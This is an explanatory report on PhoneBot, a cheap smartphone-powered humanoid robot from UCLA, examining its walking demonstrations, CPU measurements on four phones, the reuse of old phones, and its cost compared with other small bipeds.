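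Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, proved a limit on how far such errors can spread. Training values each movement partly by what follows it, so a mistake about one situation affects the estimates for those that lead to it. The error in the estimated value can be as large as

largest error in a single step ÷ (1 − γ)

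where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99, the error can grow up to 100 times. In their experiments, strictly symmetric training gave the best final results on a simulated swimmer with almost exact symmetry. On a robot arm with substantial asymmetries, it became unstable or collapsed.

PhoneBot's critic avoids errors of this kind because it trains only on real movements. The actor can still learn the wrong response if it copies a successful movement to a side where that movement would fail. This should not happen in PhoneBot's simulation, where all the servos have the same basic properties. Random differences between the legs are not a serious problem either, as long as a weak left leg is as likely as a weak right one. Su and colleagues suspected that uneven random changes to the joints had reduced the benefit of symmetry in a door-opening task, but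 their results varied too much between seeds to settle the question.

A physical PhoneBot will not be perfectly symmetric. Its servos may wear unevenly, and the phone may sit slightly off centre. Small differences seem tolerable, since Mittal and colleagues' ANYmal robot climbed boxes despite an uneven payload and worn motors. Mittal and colleagues suggest that mirrored data lets a policy adapt to a robot's asymmetries during training. But PhoneBot's simulation had no lasting asymmetry for the policy to adapt to, and the policy cannot keep learning on the phone.

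A load on one side would be a harder test. In *ReACT*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated G1 humanoid to walk with hand loads of up to 6 kg, then tested it with up to 4 kg in one hand. Even a network with exact built-in symmetry drifted sideways, and its average sideways speed varied by 0.19 m/s across no load, a left-hand load and a right-hand load. Exact symmetry only guarantees that switching the load to the other hand produces an equal drift in the opposite direction.

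Wang and colleagues reduced the variation to 0.011 m/s by estimating the force of the load, using that estimate to adjust the network's internal signals, and rewarding the robot for moving the same way with and without a load. On a physical G1 with 1.5 kg in one hand, their policy reached its goal without a collision in all 40 trials. Hou and colleagues plan to give PhoneBot lightweight arms for handling objects. Mirroring alone is unlikely to keep PhoneBot walking straight when it carries something in one hand, and its current policy has no input that measures a load.

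## What the physical robot was shown doing

Hou and colleagues ran their trained policies on a physical PhoneBot and published pictures of it walking, tracking a person with its camera, and getting up from lying face down. Their paper describes these tests in two sentences and a figure caption and gives no measurements.

### The demonstrations

The pictures show getting up more convincingly than the robot's other movements. The robot starts face down and ends upright, so it got up at least once, and its servos were evidently strong enough. It has no arms, so its legs have to lift the whole body. If both legs share the weight equally, a knee limited to 0.93 N·m can lift its half from at most about 10.5 cm away.

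Hou and colleagues trained PhoneBot's stand-up policy only from sitting and face-down positions. They call this ability "fall recovery", and Udinmwen's summary also describes the robot getting back up, but the team does not report whether it can do so from its back or side.

Still pictures are weaker evidence of walking because they cannot show how fast the robot moved or how long it kept going. The team evidently ran more walks than the figure shows, since they also watched the phone's mapping software during "qualitative walking trials". They do not say how many trials they ran.

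In the tracking demonstration, the robot keeps its camera pointed at a person. Following someone is harder because the robot also has to walk after them and keep a suitable distance. The UCLA team lists following among PhoneBot's capabilities and describes software for it, but the published demonstration shows only tracking. OpenBot's makers, by contrast, measured how much of an eight-turn route their wheeled robot covered while following someone.

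It is also unclear which of the phone's cameras PhoneBot uses to detect people. Hou and colleagues describe the app as detecting people with the rear camera, but they write "front camera" in the caption for the tracking pictures. They may mean the camera at the front of the robot.

The difference matters to anyone building a copy. If the rear camera faces forwards, a person in front of the robot cannot see the screen. Turning the phone round also reverses its readings of forward and sideways tilt. Unless the app allows for this, the robot would register a forward lean as a backward one and correct it in the wrong direction.

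The abstract also lists filming and mobile telepresence, which lets someone elsewhere see and move around through the robot, but the paper describes no test of either. Any modern phone can film or make a video call, so the open questions are whether the picture stays steady while the robot walks and whether a distant operator can steer it safely. Video could also interfere with balance, because it would share the Wi-Fi connection that carries the target angles for the servos. A call that uses a million bits per second sends about 50 times as much data as those angles.

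### What "reliable walking" would require

According to the abstract, the experiments "demonstrate reliable walking". The best support comes from simulation, where policies trained with mirrored data fell less often than the others. Several basic measurements are missing for the physical robot.

| Not reported | Why it matters for PhoneBot |
|---|---|
| Number of trials and falls | A few successful walks do not show how often the robot fails |
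| Speed reached | The policy cannot sense its forward speed, so the robot may walk more slowly than requested |
| Distance or time walked | The servos heat up, and a rare Wi-Fi delay is more likely to occur during a long walk |
| Battery life | The servos weaken as the battery runs down |
| Recovery from pushes | The training included pushes, but only in simulation |

The number of trials matters most, because even an unreliable robot sometimes walks well. If a robot falls with probability p on each walk, and one walk does not affect the next, its chance of completing n walks without a fall is:

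(1 − p)ⁿ

A photograph of a successful walk is weak evidence of reliability, since even a robot that falls on half its walks would give its makers the chance to take one about every second try. A robot that falls on a quarter of its walks still has about a 6 percent chance of completing ten in a row. Thirty walks without a fall would be much stronger evidence, since a robot that falls on one walk in ten would manage that only about 4 percent of the time.

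Such a test would need little time or equipment. At 0.5 m/s, the highest forward speed used in training, a three-metre walk takes six seconds, so thirty walks would take three minutes in total. A tape measure and a stopwatch would also be enough to measure the speed. Longer walks would still be needed to find out what happens when the servos get hot.

### The limits the UCLA team acknowledges

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that PhoneBot has no arms, that its walking policies were trained only on flat ground, and that its weak servos limit payload and dynamic movement. They do not say how much weight it can carry, and they do not list falls, overheating or Wi-Fi delays as limitations.

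Training on flat ground could be a problem even in an ordinary home. The robot was rewarded for lifting each foot to 3 cm at the highest point of a step. The foot is lower for the rest of the swing, so it could catch on a cable or the edge of a rug.

The team plans to add lightweight arms, which would use up some of PhoneBot's limited payload. Two arms with three of the robot's current servos each would add about 340 g in servos alone, nearly a fifth of its weight. The team says training for arms or uneven ground would have to account for changes in the robot's balance, its contact with the surroundings and the load on its motors. They also want a language model to turn spoken instructions and camera images into commands for skills the robot has already learned.

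### How ToddlerBot's makers tested their robot

Shi and colleagues published much fuller tests of ToddlerBot, the small Stanford humanoid whose servo model was reused for PhoneBot. To measure its payload, they locked a 3D-printed cup into its gripper and added screws until the robot fell over. It lifted up to 1,484 g, a little over 40 percent of its own weight. This test found the robot's limit, which a picture of a robot holding something cannot show.

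In a walking test, ToddlerBot attempted a square path ten times in a row while motion capture cameras precisely tracked its position. It strayed from the path, mainly because its policy was poor at turning on the spot. The simulated robot strayed too, and the real and simulated paths were notably closer to each other than either was to the target. This showed that most of the error came from the policy and relatively little from the move to a physical robot. A similar comparison for PhoneBot would help to show how accurate its simulation is.

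ToddlerBot set its 19-minute record starting with a full battery and stepping in place rather than walking across a room. A typical run would be shorter, but other researchers can compare the figure with results from their own robots.

Shi and colleagues also reported that ToddlerBot survived up to seven falls before it broke. Printing the new part took 21 minutes, and fitting it and recalibrating the robot took another 14. PhoneBot's builders would benefit from a similar count because the phone is the robot's torso. It may hit the floor in a fall, and a cracked screen can't be replaced with a 3D-printed part as a broken bracket can.

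In two further tests, ToddlerBot moved toys from a table to a wagon in 90 percent of 20 trials and from the ground to the wagon in 75 percent. With only 20 trials, the true success rate for the table test could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

### What PhoneBot's makers have released

Hou and colleagues name no licence or code repository for the released hardware design and software, and refer readers to the project's website for details. Monitor does not name a licence either. The licence matters because copyright law generally does not let people copy or modify someone else's code without permission, even if they can read it online.

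The paper gives enough detail to reconstruct much of the training, including the reward weights, the servo model and the policy's inputs. It omits other values needed for this, such as the size of the simulated pushes and several settings that determine how sharply the stand-up reward falls when the robot misses its target. It identifies the servos but not the model of the single-board computer or the battery, and it includes no full parts list or assembly instructions, so a builder depends on the released files.

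Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) is an example of a complete release. This open humanoid is made from 3D-printed and ready-made parts, and the project provides its hardware design, assembly documentation, onboard software and simulated training environments. It also includes identification tools, which measure how an individual robot behaves so that its owner can adjust the simulation to match. Such tools would be useful for PhoneBot because its stiffness setting is uncertain and its servos may differ from one another.

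### Copies built by other people

A robot's designers may not notice that their instructions leave out details they know well, such as which screw to tighten first or which cable tends to come loose. An outside builder has to rely on the files, so trying to build a working copy tests whether the files are complete enough.

As of early December 2026, two months after the paper, nobody outside UCLA appears to have reported a finished PhoneBot. Two months is too short to conclude that the plans are inadequate, since people have to find the project and order the parts before building it.

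*Phone Bot*, a page in Hu's undated portfolio, describes a similar robot, an unfinished educational humanoid with 13 degrees of freedom and an old smartphone as its computer. The page shows a computer drawing of the robot, an assembled leg and a simulation of walking. Despite the similar name and number of joints, the robot is not confirmed to be a copy of PhoneBot. Hu reports designing the structure from scratch and does not mention UCLA or its paper.

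There is much better evidence that other people can build ToddlerBot. Shi and colleagues recruited a computer science student with no hardware experience, who built a second robot from the public manual and videos in three days, including 3D printing. The student had not worked on the project before but later helped with its animations and recordings, so the test was not fully independent. Five teams elsewhere also reported building a ToddlerBot, most within a week.

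The second ToddlerBot also provides evidence about the training method, because the walking policy worked on it without new measurements of its motors. A policy for handling objects, trained on data from one robot, succeeded in 90 percent of 20 trials on the other, the same rate as on the original. PhoneBot's policies may be harder to transfer because its servos work closer to their limits, and small differences between them could matter more. Hou and colleagues do not report a test on a second PhoneBot.

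Publishing the files does not guarantee that people will use them. Berkeley Humanoid Lite, an 80 cm robot from the University of California, Berkeley, has a public design, public software and online discussion groups, and people can make it with ordinary 3D printers and parts from online shops. Yet *Berkeley Humanoid Lite and the Open Source Robotics Revolution*, an article for a 3D-printing news site, reports that "precious few people" were building it, with far fewer build videos on YouTube than the writer had expected.

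By early 2026, people had built more than 50 copies of Open Duck Mini, the small open-source biped that Kobayashi used to test a walking policy. That figure is a rough estimate by a developer of another open-source robot, and it does not cover how many of the copies walked well or how much help their builders needed. But it is good evidence that people outside a laboratory can build a small walking robot from public plans, and that a low-cost biped can attract enough builders to find mistakes in the plans.

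## Measurements on four old or cheap phones

Hou and colleagues ran the PhoneBot app on four Android phones and recorded how much of the processor (CPU) each function used.

| | Honor 9 | moto g 2025 | Galaxy A16 5G | moto g 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Used, price not given | $50 | $50–80 | $50–90 |
| Released | July 2017 | January 2025 | October 2024 | March 2024 |
| Memory | 4 or 6 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB |
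| CPU usage: app idle | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Reading the IMU 200 times a second | 12.1% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Running the policy | 9.8% | 10.3% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Vision | 17.9% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| SLAM | Did not run | 34.3% | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| Interaction with people | 2.5% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 4.3% |

The policy used 6 to 10 percent of the CPU, vision 16 to 18 percent and SLAM 25 to 34 percent. The policy works on 52 numbers, while vision searches whole camera images and SLAM also matches each image to earlier ones. Interaction used little CPU because a laptop does the speech recognition.

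On every phone, reading the IMU used more of the CPU than running the policy. Android passes each sensor reading to the app separately, so handling 200 readings a second may take more processing than running a small network 50 times a second. Elsewhere in the paper, the UCLA team writes that the app reads the IMU at the same rate as it runs the policy, 50 times a second. If so, walking needs less of the CPU than the table suggests.

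The moto g 2025 is the newest of the four, but it used more of its CPU than the moto g 2024 for everything except vision and interaction. It also used slightly more than the Honor 9 for the IMU and the policy. The Honor 9 was a flagship in 2017, and its processor is apparently still comparable to that of a budget phone more than seven years newer.

The vision figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many images each phone processed. Vision apps often skip images that arrive while the phone is busy with an earlier one, so a slow phone can show the same CPU usage as a fast one but process fewer images. OpenBot's makers avoided this problem by reporting images per second.

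### Running everything at once

On the moto g 2025, the five functions add up to about 77 percent of the CPU:

13.4 + 10.3 + 15.6 + 34.3 + 3.6 = 77.2

The total is about 67 percent on the Galaxy and 62 percent on the moto g 2024. Without SLAM, it is 42 percent on the Honor 9. These totals suggest that each phone could run all its functions together, but the paper does not say whether the loads can be added or whether the team ran the functions at the same time. Vision and SLAM might share some image processing, which would lower the total. They might also compete for memory and the fastest parts of the processor, which would slow both down.

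It is also unclear whether the CPU percentages are shares of all eight processor cores in each phone or of one core, since programs report CPU usage both ways. If 10.3 percent is a share of all eight, the policy on the moto g 2025 uses the equivalent of 82 percent of one core. Running on a single core, it would be busy for about 16 of the 20 milliseconds in each control cycle, which leaves little margin. If 10.3 percent is a share of one core, the policy needs only about 2 milliseconds per cycle, and all five functions together would use less than one core.

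### Three of the four phones are recent

The Honor 9 model was nine years old when Hou and colleagues published their paper, and the other three models were between 21 and 31 months old. According to UC San Diego's *Turning Old Phones Into Cloud Servers* (2026), people replace their smartphones every four years on average, so these three are newer than a typical phone at replacement.

The test is therefore stronger evidence that PhoneBot runs on a cheap phone than that it runs on an old one. The only old phone was a flagship that cost about $340 at launch in China, and a budget phone from the same year would probably have been slower. In OpenBot's tests, a $120 Nokia performed much worse than an older Samsung flagship.

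The three recent phones are locked to Tracfone or Total Wireless, two American prepaid services. The lock does not affect the robot, which needs only Wi-Fi. But phone companies often sell locked phones below their normal price, so buyers in other countries may pay more.

Hou and colleagues report that all four phones read the IMU, ran the policy and communicated with the motors. They do not say that the robot walked with each phone. Because the phone is the robot's torso, switching to a larger or heavier phone changes the robot's balance as well as its computing power.

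### Why SLAM did not run on the Honor 9

PhoneBot's SLAM depends on Google's ARCore. Hou and colleagues explain that the Honor 9, which they describe as a Huawei device, cannot access Google services in the United States. Missing software therefore caused the failure, which is not evidence that the processor was too slow.

Google publishes a list of phones that support ARCore, and checks each model's camera, motion sensors, design and processor before adding it. The Honor 9 is not on the main list or on a separate list for China, where owners of some Huawei phones can get ARCore from Huawei's app store. Its successor, the Honor 10, is on both. Age alone does not explain the omission, since the main list includes the Samsung Galaxy S7 from 2016.

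Adding Google services to the Honor 9 might therefore not have been enough, but the list is not conclusive. It includes the Galaxy A16 5G, but it doesn't include either moto g under the name that Hou and colleagues use, even though ARCore ran on both moto g phones.

It is also uncertain whether the Honor 9 could have run SLAM. Its total for the other functions was almost the same as the moto g 2025's, so its processor might have been powerful enough, but ARCore also needs a suitable camera and IMU. A builder could try SLAM software that does not need Google services, but would have to connect it to the PhoneBot app.

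The Honor 9 shows that limited software support can make a phone unusable for a task before its processor becomes too slow. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (Roty, Mühlberg and Determe, 2026) likewise describes limited software support from manufacturers as a key obstacle to reuse. Owners can sometimes install a different operating system, but this often disables the phone's check that only authorised software starts.

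PhoneBot avoids that problem because it runs as an ordinary Android app, so the owner can keep the original system. But a phone that no longer gets security updates is a risk on a school's Wi-Fi, especially with its camera and microphone in use. Later versions of the app may also stop supporting old versions of Android.

#### SLAM while walking

Hou and colleagues found that SLAM remained stable while the robot walked, with no obvious loss of quality, even though each step shakes the camera and can blur the images. They do not report position errors or distances, or say which phones they used.

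A simple test would be to walk the robot round a room and back to its starting mark. The distance between the app's first and last position estimates would show how much error had built up.

### What CPU usage leaves out

Average CPU use is a poor measure of response time. A phone could use 20 percent of its CPU on average and still occasionally take 100 milliseconds to finish a control cycle because Android was running something else. That could upset the robot's balance as much as a long Wi-Fi delay. A better test would time every cycle from the IMU reading to the resulting command and report the slowest cycles as well as the average.

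Heat can slow a phone during a long session. *Junkyard Computing* (Switzer, Marcano and colleagues, 2021) states that phones begin to slow their processors at around 40 to 50 °C. The researchers sealed four Nexus 4 phones and one Nexus 5 in a foam box and kept the processors more than 90 percent busy. Performance fell as the temperature rose, and the Nexus 4s shut themselves off at an internal temperature of 75 to 80 °C. The Nexus 5 did not overheat.

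PhoneBot's phone is better cooled than a phone in a sealed box, and its processor may be less busy. But vision and SLAM run continuously, and Switzer and colleagues concluded that phones are better suited to short bursts of work than to sustained loads. If heat slowed the phone during a walk, the policy might miss its 20-millisecond deadline.

CPU usage also does not show how long the battery lasts. The Pixel 3A phones that Switzer and colleagues tested drew 1.9 watts at half load with the screen and Wi-Fi off, which would drain a full battery in about six and a half hours. PhoneBot's phone also powers its screen, camera and Wi-Fi, so a similar phone on the robot would run down sooner.

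The IMU figures measure the share of the CPU used to read the sensor, not the quality of the readings. Two phones could have the same figure even if one had a noisier or slower gyroscope. Comparing the phones would require running the same policy on the same robot with each one and counting the falls.

### Old phones as computers

Many old phones are available. Switzer and colleagues report that people neither throw out nor recycle 60 to 70 percent of smartphones. Germany had about 195 million unused old phones in 2025, more than two per inhabitant, according to heise online's *Mini data centers*.

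Roty and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.3 billion mobile phones became waste in 2022. Switzer and colleagues put yearly smartphone sales at 1.5 billion, less than a third of that, so the estimate is unlikely to be a normal yearly total, even allowing for sales of simpler phones. Neither figure shows how many discarded phones still work.

Experiments at two universities show that old phones can still be useful computers. At UC San Diego, Switzer and colleagues connected ten Pixel 3A phones bought on eBay for $65 each. In tests that imitated a social network and a hotel booking service, the cluster performed about as well as large servers rented from Amazon.

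*A low-carbon computing platform from your retired phones* (Switzer and Patterson, 2026) describes a later trial at the university with 20 phones. Even at the busiest times, the phones could grade programming assignments for a class of more than 75 students with shorter delays than the usual Amazon service. The university planned to launch a cluster of 2,000 Pixel phones in autumn 2026.

Ngoy, Dar and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia tested four Nexus 5 phones, a model from 2013, for *Supporting Sustainable Computing by Repurposing E-waste Smartphones as Tiny Data Centres*. Each phone solved linear equations about a fifth as fast as a Raspberry Pi 4. The researchers concluded that old phones suit tasks that do not need a real-time response.

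Balancing a robot does need one, but the policy may be small enough for even a Nexus 5 to run. Hou and colleagues do not give the size of their network. A network with 200,000 connections, a common size for walking policies, needs about 400,000 arithmetic operations per run, or 20 million a second at 50 runs a second. The Nexus 5 phones managed about 164 million a second in the Tartu test. Vision and SLAM need more computation, so the Tartu conclusion is more relevant to them.

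The batteries are a bigger obstacle. Ngoy and colleagues write that discarded phones usually have defective batteries, and that phone batteries typically fall below 80 percent of their original capacity after two to three years. They replaced the battery with an external power supply. The University of Tartu puts the cost at about 8 euros per phone. The planned UC San Diego cluster uses only the phones' main circuit boards, without batteries, screens or cameras.

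PhoneBot needs many more of the phone's parts to work than a data centre does. The robot does not power the phone, so the battery has to hold a charge. Walking requires a working IMU and Wi-Fi, following people requires the camera, and controlling the app requires the touchscreen. Many phones that could serve in a data centre would therefore be unsuitable for PhoneBot.

### Testing phones from drawers

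A test of typical old phones would need a sample not chosen for quality. Researchers could ask households for every unused smartphone they own, including those with cracked screens or weak batteries, and draw 20 at random. They would record how many switch on, hold a charge and install the app.

Each working phone would then control the same robot for half an hour while simultaneously running every function it supports. The researchers would record the slowest control cycles, the phone's temperature, the battery drain and the number of falls. They would also need to repeat the walk with a phone known to work well, to tell whether the phone or the robot caused a fall.

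If all 20 phones passed, the researchers could be fairly confident that at least 86 percent of the phones in those households would work. If some failed, it would still be useful to know why, because a worn battery can often be replaced, but a slow gyroscope or missing software support is much harder to fix.

### Whether PhoneBot reduces waste

Hou and colleagues present the phone as a way to save money and simplify the robot, not to reduce waste. Some press coverage, however, emphasised giving old phones a new use.

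Manufacturing causes 70 to 85 percent of a smartphone's lifetime carbon emissions, according to Switzer and colleagues, so using an old phone reduces emissions if it avoids manufacturing another device. They estimate that a phone used as a server reuses parts responsible for 85 percent of its manufacturing emissions. The rest comes from the screen and sensors, which sit idle in a server but which PhoneBot uses.

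But Switzer and colleagues also point out that emissions from any added parts must be counted. PhoneBot's 13 servos together weigh 744 g, roughly four times as much as a phone, and the robot also needs a single-board computer, a battery and a frame. Weight is a poor guide to environmental harm, because making computer chips emits far more per gram than making plastic parts. Still, someone who builds PhoneBot just to use up an old phone almost certainly creates more waste than they prevent.

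The comparison is more favourable for a school that was going to buy a small walking robot anyway. Reusing a phone would save it from buying a new camera, IMU and main computer, though it would need the servos either way. If the school bought a new $50 phone for the robot, it would save money but would not reuse anything.

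## What PhoneBot costs compared with other small walking robots

PhoneBot's body costs about $400 in parts, while the five small robots that Hou and colleagues compare it with cost $3,500 to $13,800. That estimate is roughly right at 2026 servo prices. But some small bipeds missing from the comparison don't use a phone but cost about the same. Most of PhoneBot's saving comes from its cheap servos.

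### The comparison in the paper

Hou and colleagues give the following figures, except for the last column, which divides each price by the number of joints.

| Robot | Height | Weight | Joints | Price | Price per joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOTIS OP3 | 51 cm | 3.5 kg | 20 | $13,800 | $690 |
| BRUCE | 70 cm | 4.8 kg | 16 | $9,000 | $563 |
| ToddlerBot | 56 cm | 3.4 kg | 30 | $6,000 | $200 |
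| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | 80 cm | 16.0 kg | 22 | $5,000 | $227 |
| HighTorque Mini Pi | 52 cm | 7.0 kg | 12 | $3,500 | $292 |
| PhoneBot | 48 cm | 1.8 kg | 13 | About $400 | $31 |

PhoneBot's price doesn't include the phone, although its weight does. With a $50 phone, the robot costs about $450, still far less than any of the others.

The prices do not all cover the same things. The OP3, BRUCE and the Mini Pi are sold as products, so their prices include assembly, testing, support and the seller's profit. The figures for ToddlerBot, Berkeley Humanoid Lite and PhoneBot cover only parts, which the buyer has to put together. A company that sold finished PhoneBots would need to charge well over $400.

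The robots also differ in what they can do, since four of the five have arms. The exception, the Mini Pi, has 12 joints, as many as PhoneBot has in its legs. It is the closest to PhoneBot in build but weighs nearly four times as much.

Heavier and taller robots need stronger motors, which cost more. ToddlerBot's makers used the rule that the torque a robot needs is proportional to its height times its mass. By that rule, the OP3 and ToddlerBot need about twice as much torque as PhoneBot, the Mini Pi about four times as much, and Berkeley Humanoid Lite about 15 times as much.

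### Whether $400 pays for the parts

Hou and colleagues price each servo at $23.90. The robot's thirteen servos cost $310.70, which leaves about $89 for the battery, single-board computer, frame, cables and screws. The paper does not list separate prices for those parts.

The same servo used to cost about twice as much. ROBOTIS lowered its list price from $49.90 to $44.90 in January 2021 (*XL430 Price Change & X-Series Accessories*, 2020). RobotShop still sold it for $49.90 in December 2024 (*ROBOTIS DYNAMIXEL XL430-W250-T Smart Servo Actuator*). Knittle wrote on the ROBOTIS website that a price cut in mid-2025 had made the servo notably more affordable, but gave no figure (*2025 DYNAMIXEL Roundup*, 2025). By May 2026, the price in ROBOTIS's American shop was $27.50 (*DYNAMIXEL XL Series*).

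Prices in Europe vary too. The British shop RoboSavvy's page *Dynamixel XL430-W250-T* lists a price of £27.20, apparently including value-added tax (VAT). Funduinoshop, which delivers across Europe, lists €42.81 with VAT on its page *DYNAMIXEL XL430-W250-T*.

| Where the price comes from | One servo | Thirteen servos |
|---|---|---|
| List price from January 2021 | $44.90 | $583.70 |
| American retailer, December 2024 | $49.90 | $648.70 |
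| Manufacturer's American shop, May 2026 | $27.50 | $357.50 |
| PhoneBot paper, October 2026 | $23.90 | $310.70 |
| British shop, undated | £27.20 | £353.60 |
| European shop, June 2026 | €42.81 | €556.53 |

An import tariff probably explains the difference between the paper's price and the one in the manufacturer's American shop, because $27.50 is 15 percent more than $23.90. Other prices in that shop fit the same pattern. The 2XL430, a related servo that drives two joints, costs $149.39, which is $129.90 plus 15 percent. RobotShop's *ROBOTIS DYNAMIXEL 2XL430-W250-T Smart Servo Actuator* lists the same price as including American tariffs. ROBOTIS's *New Releases* has a similar note about tariffs beside one of its robot arms.

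The OP3's $13,800 is also exactly 15 percent more than $12,000. If that price also includes the tariff, the comparison is between an OP3 price with the tariff and a PhoneBot price without it. The difference is tiny compared with the price gap between the two robots, but it matters to someone with a $400 budget.

#### The remaining $89

A careful builder could probably buy the other parts for $89. PhoneBot's servos weigh 744 g and a typical phone about 200 g, which leaves roughly 860 g for the rest of the robot. Plastic for 3D printing costs about $20 per kilogram, so a printed frame would cost less than $20. The Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a basic single-board computer with Wi-Fi, launched at $15, and a suitable lithium battery costs around $25. About $30 would remain for wiring, screws, a voltage converter and the circuit that connects the board to the servos.

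If each servo costs $27.50 and the other parts still cost $89, the total rises to about $447. Shipping, sales tax, a battery charger and access to a 3D printer are extra. Spoken conversation also requires a laptop, which neither total includes.

At the European shop, the servos alone cost more than PhoneBot's whole stated price. Even with the shop's discount of up to 10 percent for schools and students, they would cost about €500.

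The $400 figure is therefore credible for October 2026, but it depends on where the builder buys the servos. Before the 2025 price cut, a builder paying the normal retail price for the same servos could not have built the robot for $400.

### Cheap robots missing from the comparison

Open Duck Mini, an open-source biped, is 42 cm tall, and its parts cost less than $400. It has a movable head but no arms. A Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W runs its walking policy and a separate IMU measures its tilt, so the price includes the computer and motion sensor that PhoneBot gets from a phone.

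Microduck, a smaller biped at 25 cm, has 15 servos and costs $399. Its makers began taking preorders in August 2026, two months before the PhoneBot paper. Another small biped, Bimo, costs $500.

The Chinese company Noetix sells a much larger robot, Bumi, for 9,998 yuan (roughly $1,400) in China, though some resellers abroad charge far more. Bumi is 94 cm tall, weighs 12 kg and has arms. It has 21 joints, so at the Chinese price it costs about $67 per joint, less than a third of the figure for Berkeley Humanoid Lite.

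In May 2026, Hugging Face estimated that the parts for the two-legged version of its LeRobot Humanoid cost about $2,500, depending on suppliers, shipping and taxes.

The cheapest of the five robots in the paper's comparison is the Mini Pi, at $3,500. InternetUA reported that as the starting price for ready-made alternatives to PhoneBot, but Bumi costs less than half as much in China. PhoneBot is not ready-made. Builders have to assemble it themselves, as they do Open Duck Mini and the LeRobot Humanoid, so it makes more sense to compare PhoneBot's $400 in parts with the cost of Open Duck Mini's parts.

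Hou and colleagues say they compare popular small humanoid platforms, which may be why they left out duck-shaped robots. That is reasonable for a paper about humanoid research, but a school that wants to teach how robots learn to walk has less reason to care whether the robot is humanoid.

### How much the phone saves

PhoneBot's $400 price, which Udinmwen's headline links to "cheap phone technology", does not include a phone. A phone can therefore make the robot cheaper only by replacing parts that would cost more.

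The phone replaces very few parts if the robot only needs to walk. PhoneBot already has a single-board computer, and Open Duck Mini runs a walking policy on a $15 board. If PhoneBot's board is about as fast, the robot needs only an IMU to walk without a phone. An IMU module costs about $30, which is less than a $50 phone. The robot would also be lighter, and its commands could go from the board to the servos by cable without first crossing a Wi-Fi link.

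The phone saves more money if the robot also has to recognise people, map a room and offer a touchscreen. The Raspberry Pi 5, a faster single-board computer, is a fair substitute for a cheap phone's processor. Its four cores are the same type as the two fast cores in the moto g 2025, although the phone also has six slower ones.

The table below gives approximate prices for the parts that would replace the phone, using launch prices for the Raspberry Pi boards, camera and touchscreen.

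| Part | Walking only | Walking, vision, sound and touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| IMU module | $30 | $30 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with 4 GB of memory | Not needed | $60 |
| Camera | Not needed | $25 |
| Touchscreen | Not needed | $60 |
| Microphone and speaker | Not needed | $15 |
| Basic board that the Raspberry Pi 5 replaces | Still needed | −$15 |
| Total added cost | $30 | $175 |

A full-featured PhoneBot built without a phone would therefore cost about $575. A $50 phone saves about $125 of that, or 22 percent, and a phone the builder already owns saves the whole $175, or 30 percent.

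These savings are substantial for a cheap robot, but they account for very little of the price difference between PhoneBot and the other robots in the paper. The Mini Pi costs $3,050 more than PhoneBot with a $50 phone, and $125 is about 4 percent of that. Hou and colleagues also list the Mini Pi as having no perception system, so it has no camera-based vision that a phone could replace.

The saving would be larger compared with a robot that has a more powerful computer. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for running AI models on robots, launched at $249 in December 2024. If it replaced the Raspberry Pi 5, the separate parts would add $364, and a $50 phone would save $314. That is still about a tenth of the difference between PhoneBot and the Mini Pi. The comparison also favors the phone, because the Jetson has a much stronger graphics processor.

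Computer prices have risen since those launches. In *Why we benchmark prices every quarter* (2026), the robot distributor Robotics Center reported increases of 8 to 30 percent for the Jetson Orin Nano Super and the 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5, and attributed them to the price of memory. A 30 percent increase on the $60 board would add $18 to the saving from using a phone. New phones also need memory, so their prices may rise too, but that wouldn't affect someone who uses a phone they already own.

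At the same time, Robotics Center lowered the price of the educational version of the Unitree G1 humanoid by $2,850, to below $19,000. If robot bodies keep getting cheaper while computers get more expensive, reusing a phone will save a larger share of the robot's total cost.

### What cheap servos and missing arms save

PhoneBot's price depends much more on its servos. ROBOTIS's *DYNAMIXEL X-Series* lists a similar model, the XC430, at $137.89. The XC430 has metal gears instead of plastic ones, and ROBOTIS describes its range as stronger and more durable. The high-performance XM430-W350 costs $333.39 from ROBOTIS.

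The next table shows what PhoneBot's body would cost with each servo, based on prices in the manufacturer's American shop plus $89 for the other parts.

| Servo | Price of one | Thirteen servos | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL430 (used in PhoneBot) | $27.50 | $358 | $447 |
| XC430 | $137.89 | $1,793 | $1,882 |
| XM430-W350 | $333.39 | $4,334 | $4,423 |

With the most expensive of the three servos, PhoneBot would cost more than the Mini Pi, even though it uses a phone. The OP3 has 20 servos of that type, which at the same price would total $6,668, nearly half the robot's cost.

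PhoneBot's builders also saved more from the XL430 servo's price cut than from using a phone. The cut from $49.90 to $27.50 per servo saved them $291 on thirteen servos. Using a phone instead of a Raspberry Pi 5 saves at most $175.

Despite their limits, cheap servos make repairs affordable. Replacing a broken XL430 costs $27.50, while replacing a servo on an OP3 would cost about 12 times as much.

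#### Arms

Leaving out the arms saves little directly. Two arms with three XL430 servos each would add $165 for the servos, plus some plastic and wiring. That would bring the price of PhoneBot's body to a little over $600, still far below the Mini Pi's.

Leaving out arms could save much more on the legs than on the arms themselves, because the legs would have to carry the arms and anything they picked up. PhoneBot's leg servos already work close to their limits. If the builder had to replace all 12 with XC430s, the legs would cost $1,325 more, about eight times the price of the arm servos.

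Arms add a lot to the cost of a robot with expensive servos. Eight of the OP3's joints are in its arms and head, and the servos for those joints alone would cost about $2,700.

The savings from using weak servos and from having no arms are hard to separate. PhoneBot can use $27.50 servos because it is small and light, and it is light partly because it has no arms. Berkeley Humanoid Lite could not use servos this weak because it weighs nearly nine times as much.

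### When a phone is still worth using

Anyone with a suitable spare phone gets a camera, touchscreen, microphone, speaker, battery and a processor much faster than a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W at no extra cost. A school that builds 15 full-featured robots would save about $2,600 if it uses phones it already has, or about $1,900 if it buys $50 phones. It could save more by sharing phones between robots, because no cable connects the phone to the body.

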